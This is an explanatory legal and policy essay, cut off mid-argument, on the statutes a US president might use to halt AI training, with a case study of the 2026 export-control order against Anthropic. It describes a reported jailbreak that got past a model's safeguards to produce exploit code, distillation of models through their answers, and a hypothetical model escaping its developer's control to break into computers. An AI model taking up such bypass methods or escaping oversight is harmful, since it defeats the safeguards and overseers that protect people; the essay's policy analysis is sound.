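# Can a US President Halt Domestic AI Development? The Legal Powers and Their Limits

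## Where a president's power over private companies comes from

The US president has no general legal power to stop private companies from developing artificial intelligence, and Congress has passed no statute granting one. But a president could use several existing statutes, most of them written to address other problems, to stop parts of the work, such as sending a model abroad or dealing with a foreign buyer. How close a president could come to halting development this way depends on what each statute covers and how broadly judges will let a president interpret it.

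Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train AI models and then deploy them. Training is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable, and deployment is making the trained model available for use. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft own much of the computing power that developers rent, and chip makers such as Nvidia supply the processors. Google is a developer, a cloud provider and a chip maker.

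Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the statutes broadly in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. They asked whether the government could use existing law to license AI hardware and the creation and release of the most advanced models. Their short answer was no, but they ranked the legal authorities the government might use. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in the interest of national defence, ranked first. Export controls came second, followed by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign party has an interest. They ranked less promising options lower, such as a 1934 communications law and the federal rules on dangerous germs.

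Bullock and colleagues estimated how likely the government was to use each statute, but declined to estimate how likely that use was to survive a court challenge. Since they wrote in July 2024, the Supreme Court has narrowed IEEPA, and the Commerce Department has used export controls against an AI developer.

### What an executive order can do

Presidents usually act by executive order, a signed and published instruction. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that a president can use one to announce policy and direct executive branch officials and agencies. Because an executive order is not a statute, a private company has no duty to obey it unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power over the thing ordered.

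Bullock was writing about an order against state AI laws that Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order could not override those laws, although some headlines described it as doing so. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) came to the same view, because the Constitution gives the president no such power and Congress has not delegated it.

Trump's AI orders of 2026 mostly avoid the problem because he addressed them to the government itself. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in September he made "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI, which binds federal employees but not companies such as OpenAI. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has more substance. It directs several agencies to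 design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but Trump or a successor could remove that clause with a later order.

Joe Biden had gone further in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training, their safety tests and their protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The department could require this of companies because it had a statute to use. It appears to have relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, according to Bullock and colleagues. Republican officials and some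 industry lobbyists questioned whether section 705 allowed this, though nobody had sued by July 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile. An order to halt AI development would also have to instruct an agency to use a power over companies that Congress has granted.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without a statute authorizing him to do so. The steel companies and their workers had been in dispute over a new contract since late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea. Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, which failed to settle it, and on 4 April 1952 the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops, since almost every weapon needed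 steel. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as his operating managers. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

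Truman had a lawful alternative. He could have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to get the workers back to their jobs for eighty days, according to Teaching American History, a collection of historical documents. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and it had a reputation as anti-union.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In court, the government argued that the president had "inherent power" to avert a national catastrophe under Article II of the Constitution, which gives him the executive power, requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and makes him commander of the armed forces. The government did not claim that any statute covered the seizure. Its lawyers admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed the taking of property, and they called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too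 cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A district judge rejected the inherent power argument on 30 April. An appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May.

On 2 June 1952, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". No statute authorised the seizure, and Black did not find the power in Article II either. Commanders have broad authority where there is fighting, he reasoned, but keeping labour disputes from stopping production is a job for lawmakers. He also noted that the order resembled a statute, since it gave reasons in a preamble, set rules of conduct and authorised an official to write more rules. An order forbidding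 AI training above a certain size would take much the same form.

The justices in the majority did not all share the same reasoning. Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site, lists five separate concurring opinions, and Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, counts only Black and William O. Douglas as insisting on specific authority for a seizure. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion became the most important. He thought a president's power varies with what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three categories on that basis.

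### Where a bare order to halt AI would fall

A president might order every developer to stop training and cite nothing more specific than the "authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws". Trump's June 2026 order opens with those words, which is harmless because the order instructs agencies. Truman's order used nearly the same words.

Jackson considered a president strongest when acting with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. An order to halt AI development falls into this category only if a statute covers the halt and the president stays within its terms, so most of the legal argument over halting AI is about how to read particular statutes.

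Jackson described a "zone of twilight" where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power. There the president must rely on independent powers, and the result tends to depend more on events than on theory. Government lawyers would try to place an AI order in this zone if no statute supported it. They would argue that Congress has never decided whether a company may train a large model and that the danger is too urgent to wait. But silence from Congress only leaves room for powers the president already has, and the power to regulate domestic business belongs to Congress. Jackson also placed the steel case outside the zone because Congress had already written three procedures for taking over industrial property and Truman had used none of them. Opponents of an AI halt would look for similar procedures, and they would find conditions and limits in the export, emergency and defence production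 laws.

Jackson's remaining category is for a president who acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the order only by finding that Congress has no say over the subject. The steel seizure fell into this category. Congress had considered seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947 and voted it down. Challengers to an AI halt might have to argue that the limits in existing statutes imply a similar refusal. IEEPA, for instance, covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so a president who stopped wholly American projects by bare order would be taking a similar power without its main condition. Judges would differ on whether to accept that inference. Their disagreement may not matter much, because a bare order would probably lose in the twilight zone too, unless there had been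 an attack or something close to one.

### If an attack or an escaped system were imminent

Some of the justices who ruled against Truman did not rule out presidential power in a graver emergency. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the strike was not comparable to an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, and that the Court was not deciding what a president could do about those. Justice Tom Clark went further and said that the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency. The three dissenters would have upheld the steel seizure, which means that five of the nine justices accepted or left open some presidential power to act alone.

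A president could build on this if a foreign state were about to launch an AI-run attack on the electricity grid, or if a model had copied itself out of its developer's control and was breaking into other computers. The argument would be roughly that the commander in chief may repel an attack without waiting for Congress, and so may order the shutdown of any known machines the attack comes from or depends on, whoever owns them.

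Jackson's vote would have been the hardest to predict. He wanted to give a president wide latitude to use military command against the outside world, but none to turn it inward "because of a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor". An escaped American model fits neither description, because the machines are at home and in private hands, but the escape is not a lawful economic struggle. We can only guess how a court today would classify it.

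The argument gets weaker as the order gets wider. It is a decent basis for cutting the power to one data centre tonight, but a poor one for forbidding every developer to train for three months in case another model escapes, because most of those developers have no part in any attack and a president would have time to ask Congress. Clark also required the president to follow any procedure Congress has laid down for the type of crisis at hand. He took this from *Little v. Barreme*, an early case about the ship *Flying Fish*. Congress had authorised the seizure of vessels sailing to French ports, but the president's instructions also covered vessels coming from them, and the Court held that those instructions had no authority.

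None of this guarantees that a president will be restrained in a real crisis. Jackson acknowledged this when he wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers." A lecture published by LawAI, Bullock's institute, lists the expansion of emergency powers first among five ways AI will concentrate authority in the White House.

### What declaring a national emergency adds

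Declaring a national emergency lets a president use powers that Congress has already granted in other statutes for emergencies. The Attorney General counted ninety-nine such grants in 1939. The declaration creates no power by itself. Truman's steel order cited an emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, but the Supreme Court still struck the order down. A president can use the main powers of the Defense Production Act, and the current export control statute, without declaring an emergency.

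For the statutes that do depend on a declaration, the procedure comes from the National Emergencies Act, which Congress passed in 1976:

1. The president declares an emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act contains no definition of an emergency.
2. The president names the provisions of law under which officials will act, either in the declaration or in an executive order. Any such order also goes to Congress and into the Federal Register. Until the president has done this, nobody may use an emergency power.
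3. While the emergency lasts, the president sends Congress the significant orders and rules issued under it, and reports on its cost for each six-month period.
4. Within six months, and every six months after that, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
5. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, publishes a notice continuing it and sends that notice to Congress.
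6. It ends sooner if the president proclaims its end or if a joint resolution ending it becomes law.

Naming the statutes, as the Act requires, is the step most likely to cause trouble for someone drafting a halt. Before the Act, a president could impose a measure first and cite an emergency power for it later. When Richard Nixon put a surcharge on imports in 1971, he cited trade laws. The government turned to a wartime emergency statute only after importers sued, as Chief Justice John Roberts recalled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's February ruling against Trump's tariffs. Now a president who has cited the wrong emergency statute can issue another order citing a better one, but the new citation should not retroactively authorize what officials did before it.

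Congress cannot easily end an emergency that the president wants to continue. The president can veto a joint resolution to end it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The original Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. Congress replaced that with the joint resolution in 1985, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

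Yearly renewal has not been much of an obstacle. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still running, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. A 90-day halt would end before the first six-month review was due. Congress could act sooner. The Act gives a committee fifteen days to report a resolution and the full chamber three days to vote on it, in one house and then the other. Unless members voted to slow it down, a resolution could pass both houses in about five weeks, but the president who ordered the halt could then veto it.

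Even with a declaration in force and a statute named, the president has to show that the statute covers the order. Judges may apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political weight. Under the doctrine, vague wording is not enough, even if it could literally cover the order, and judges grow more suspicious when no earlier president has read the statute that way. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to read a law on "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. In 2023 it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as permission to cancel $430 billion of loans. Roberts wrote in the tariff case that the doctrine applies to emergency statutes too, though only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. A nationwide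 halt to AI training would be a major question by any of these measures, so a president would want a statute whose words plainly cover it.

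## Deciding what the order must stop

A president has to decide what a halt will stop before looking for a statute that plainly covers it. An order could target a model's initial training, the later training that improves it, its use in the developer's own research, its public release, the publication of its weights, the supply of chips, or AI research itself. The choice determines who would have to obey and how officials could catch a violation.

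### Initial training and the compute threshold

Initial training, or pretraining, teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Only a handful of US companies do it at the largest scale. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI could each use 0.6 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

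OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of that hardware, so the government could also stop them by ordering their cloud providers to refuse the work. That would be less effective against Google and Meta, which own huge numbers of chips.

A ban on all training would cover students and hospitals, so the order needs a cut-off. The usual choice is a compute threshold, a limit on the total arithmetic operations used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers this to testing what a model can do, because tests can miss unknown dangers and officials can apply a threshold before the model exists.

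Officials can count the operations by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. This is the formula in the EU's guidelines, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, applies it to each stage of training.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

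- Together the chips do 100,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^19 operations a second.
- Reaching 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ (4×10^19) = 2.5 million seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run passes 10^26 in about 29 days.

A developer starting from zero would need about 32,000 of the same chips to pass 10^26 within 90 days. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in under two days if the company had used it for nothing else.

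Experts disagree about where to set the limit. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared four proposals for international agreements and found outright bans starting at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Biden's 2023 order used 10^26, but only to trigger reporting requirements.

An illegal run of this size would be hard to hide completely. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these need unusually large cooling plants. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at a hundredth, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. A new run that broke a 90-day limit of 10^26 operations would need about three times the minimum capacity that satellites can reliably spot.

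But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, officials would need inspectors, company records or an employee willing to talk. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most operations the customer could have done. The customer could try to get around this by splitting the run among several providers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts training spread over many small sites among the main threats to any such limit, and leading developers keep publishing better ways to train like this.

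### Where a compute threshold fails

After pretraining, developers train a model further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. A limit on this training would apply to the same companies, but officials would find violations harder to detect because the runs can be smaller and the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

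Later training can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pretraining, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, it put its effort into later training of a smaller model. A threshold based on training computation can therefore cover an older model but not its better successor.

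One remedy is a separate limit on further training of an existing model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that bans training above 10^24 operations but caps this further training at 10^23. Someone would still have to decide which computation counts toward the limit. The Thomson developers ran 32 extra chips during each reinforcement learning stage to score the model's answers, and they included those chips in the total. A company trying to stay under a limit would probably leave them out.

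More efficient methods also weaken a threshold. The estimates Barnett collected suggest that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer could match today's result after 90 days with between a quarter and nearly two-thirds less computation. Some companies have moved faster. In September 2026 the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The run used about half as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining and was hundreds of times below 10^26 operations.

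A developer can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer before it answers. This could raise a model trained below the threshold to the level of those above it, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, although the gains level off until researchers find ways to use the extra computation. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models given later training that lets them benefit from long computation. The lower threshold would cover far more companies.

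In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure would reflect better methods as well as more chips. That matters because loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to a calculation in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

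However, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, an objection Anthropic's chief science officer raises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters. Among openly published reasoning models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov doubts we can assume that leading closed models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap on loss would at best halve the speed of progress.

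Companies could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it is. Counting operations is crude, but it is the better choice for a short emergency order because a company can work out the total before training starts and an official can check it against a rental contract.

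### Internal use, release and published weights

Developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* priced OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, and found that the total doubled roughly every month in autumn 2026. A ban on using models for AI research would apply only to the developer, but outsiders would see almost nothing of the banned work. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. To detect violations, officials would need access to the company's logs or a whistleblower.

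Public release is much easier to police, because a company cannot secretly sell a model to millions of people. It is harder to prove how much computation went into the model. When developers do not publish the figure, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's size and training data, from the chips used, or, if those details are unavailable, from test scores. A company accused of breaking the order would dispute such an estimate, so the order should require developers to report the figure.

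Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An order could bind the developer and any US website hosting the files, and officials would notice a violation at once, but people around the world might have copies by then. According to Barnett, proving that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. The order also would not apply to Chinese developers, whose best open models are not far behind the best closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind them in cyber capabilities.

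### Chips and research

An order could stop new chips from reaching data centres. It would bind designers such as Nvidia and Google, their suppliers and the buyers, and shipping and sales records would expose most violations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A 90-day stop would do little to training already under way, because developers would keep the chips they have, but it would hurt them later by delaying large shipments. Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

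Research is the hardest activity to restrict. Limits would have to cover company staff, academics and independent programmers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Those methods would work less well if AI systems did the research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research limits to hold back AI for more than a few months, since better methods would keep making the threshold less effective. A 90-day order can probably omit research limits, but a president who keeps renewing it would need to add them.

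### What a technical halt requires

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that a government may need to be able to restrict initial training, later training and the running of finished models. Limits on training may be enough if nobody has yet built a dangerous model, but once somebody has, officials must also control the computers that could run it.

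They graded 35 measures by how ready the technology is. Officials could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres, set compute thresholds and impose controls at individual sites. Gathering chips into declared data centres would take significant work. The least developed measures include chips that report their own location, chips that enforce limits on their own use, and monitoring of consumer computers.

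A president issuing a 90-day order would have to rely on enforcement tools that already exist. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site, so the order would expire before that deadline. But they expect officials could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, and those are the sites that matter for runs of 10^26 operations. A short halt would depend mostly on a few well-known companies obeying, with records and inspections to catch any that did not. It would be much less effective against a company willing to hide a run among its ordinary work.

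### The sample order

The sample order has three parts. For 90 days:

1. No US company may start or continue a training run above 10^26 operations.
2. No US company may release a new model trained above that level.
3. US cloud providers must refuse such work.

The count covers every stage of a model's training, including reinforcement learning, so a company cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work into smaller runs. The limit also forbids further training of any model already above 10^26, even to fix a safety fault, and a real order would probably need an exception for such fixes. "Release" means giving anyone outside the company access to the model or its weights. Models already on the market may stay there, and companies may keep using their unreleased models internally. They may also buy chips, do research and train smaller models. Some would presumably spend the 90 days finding better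 training methods.

The law treats domestic work differently from dealings with foreigners, so the order has two narrower versions:

- **The domestic version** applies the same bans to an American-owned company that trains in US data centres, with American staff, investors and customers. Real developers have foreign ties, but this version shows what a president could do without relying on them.
- **The foreign-access version** lets US companies train models and release them to Americans. It forbids them to give people abroad, or foreign nationals in the United States, access to a new model trained above 10^26 operations or to its weights. Cloud providers must refuse to train such models for foreign customers.

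The table matches each target to statutes that might apply to it. Besides the Defense Production Act and IEEPA, these include the Export Control Reform Act, which governs exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The Communications Act covers networks, the Federal Power Act covers electricity supply, and the Invention Secrecy Act and Atomic Energy Act restrict some sensitive research. The table lists a statute if its subject overlaps with the target, whether or not a court would accept that use of it.

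| Target | In the sample order? | Statutes that might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Defense Production Act; IEEPA; Communications Act; Federal Power Act |
| Later training | Yes, if the model's total is above 10^26 | Defense Production Act; IEEPA; Communications Act; Federal Power Act |
| Internal use for AI research | No | Defense Production Act; Export Control Reform Act, where foreign staff have access |
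| Public release | Yes, for new models above 10^26 | Defense Production Act; Export Control Reform Act; IEEPA; Communications Act |
| Publication of weights | Yes, for new models above 10^26 | Defense Production Act; Export Control Reform Act; IEEPA |
| Chip supply | No | Defense Production Act; Export Control Reform Act; IEEPA |
| AI research | No | Invention Secrecy Act; Atomic Energy Act; Export Control Reform Act, where foreigners receive the results |

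## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the only statute in that table that the government has already used to take a leading AI model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two newest models. Within hours nobody, including Americans, could use them. The controls lasted eighteen days. They are the nearest thing to a precedent for the sample order, although they restricted only access to finished models and rested on a doubtful reading of the law.

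### How export controls work

ECRA gives the president power to control exports. The Commerce Department exercises that power through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules apply to goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

BIS puts the most sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each type a classification number with technical specifications. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy research group IAPS. Most other American commercial products fall into a category called EAR99, and companies can usually export them without a licence. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.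 Even an ordinary product may need one if the buyer builds missiles or works for a foreign intelligence service. BIS reviews licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments.

ECRA defines an export as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons include engineers on work visas but not US citizens or green-card holders. If BIS controlled a model's weights and a Canadian engineer on a work visa opened the file in San Francisco, BIS would treat that as an export to Canada.

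Under section 734.7 of the regulations, software and technology are published, and so fall outside the EAR, once the owner makes them available to the public without limits on passing them on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a plausible argument for Anthropic. It looks weak for a model that people use through a website, because subscribers receive the model's answers while the company keeps the weights secret. It is a strong argument for a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download.

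BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can do so quickly because ECRA exempts it from most of the usual rulemaking procedure. In November 2026 the Commerce Department used ECRA to restrict AI chip sales without first inviting comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

An is-informed letter is faster still. BIS privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export, and the requirement takes effect at once. ECRA specifically provides for such individual notices. Commerce has sent them fairly often to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters often precede a public rule on the same subject.

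### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

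At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

He had not forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans. But the company switched both models off for everyone that night because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and later posts, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

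### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

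*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside a fuller one from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

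Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic posted on 30 June, confirmed that the report had come from researchers at Amazon, one of the company's main investors and cloud providers. It also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

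Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but it published a comparison that others could check, while the government published no technical evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The government's motives are harder to judge because its relations with Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

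### How the controls came off

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, and its technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Fable remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick also kept the right to change the terms or the list "at any time".

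The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

On 17 July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order went through no interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments sign off on licences, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked what would happen if the next developer declined to cooperate voluntarily,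 Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a statute about emerging technology, neither of which is well suited to an order covering every foreigner in the world.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users, or in a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk a factual basis. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used that ground to impose a worldwide requirement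 regardless of the user's country or purpose.

Government lawyers could answer that a model on the internet has no fixed destination. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a server in Toronto, so a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade. This argument helps explain a ban on anonymous users abroad much more than a ban on a British engineer whom Anthropic had already hired and vetted. Lutnick's second letter dropped that part of the ban after two weeks.

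The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by is-informed letter. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. But the section applies to technologies the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had completed this process before treating Fable and Mythos as emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process.

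Kessler's testimony weakens the government's position here. He was describing is-informed letters in general, and an ordinary letter about a risky customer may need no outside review. A letter that depends on section 4817 is harder to defend if nobody identified the technology. Commerce could argue that some earlier listing of AI as an emerging technology was enough, or that the military-intelligence rule supports the letter without section 4817. The second argument is safer, but it would use a rule about a few countries to justify a worldwide ban.

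There is also some doubt about what Lutnick was controlling. The Biden administration had put the weights of some closed models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves, and Mayer Brown says this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. "Technology" means information needed to make or use some other item, so the department should be able to name that item, and Lutnick did not.

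### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers back. The weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud providers, so users never receive a copy of the model. Lutnick's order could bind Anthropic only if letting people use the model counts as exporting it.

BIS has long taken the opposite view of similar services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that letting foreigners use software on a remote computer is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, which are still on the BIS website. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that being able to access technology does not count as a release, because nothing has been revealed, and that even a brief look at an item may not count.

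The government has three main arguments for treating AI models differently.

1. **Users can copy the model through its answers.** In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models, which makes it awkward for the company to deny that access can transfer capability.

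Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, a chat should not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

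The comparison is good but imperfect. Distillation is cheap enough for companies to do repeatedly, and it produces a rival model. That would support restrictions on customers who send millions of suspicious queries, but it is a poor reason to treat one person's question about a spreadsheet as an export of Fable.

2. **The answers may themselves be technology.** Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could qualify if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of remote use, because the company plainly does send the answer to the user. If a model emailed a foreign customer the design of a controlled missile part, it would be odd for the company to escape the law because a machine had written the design.

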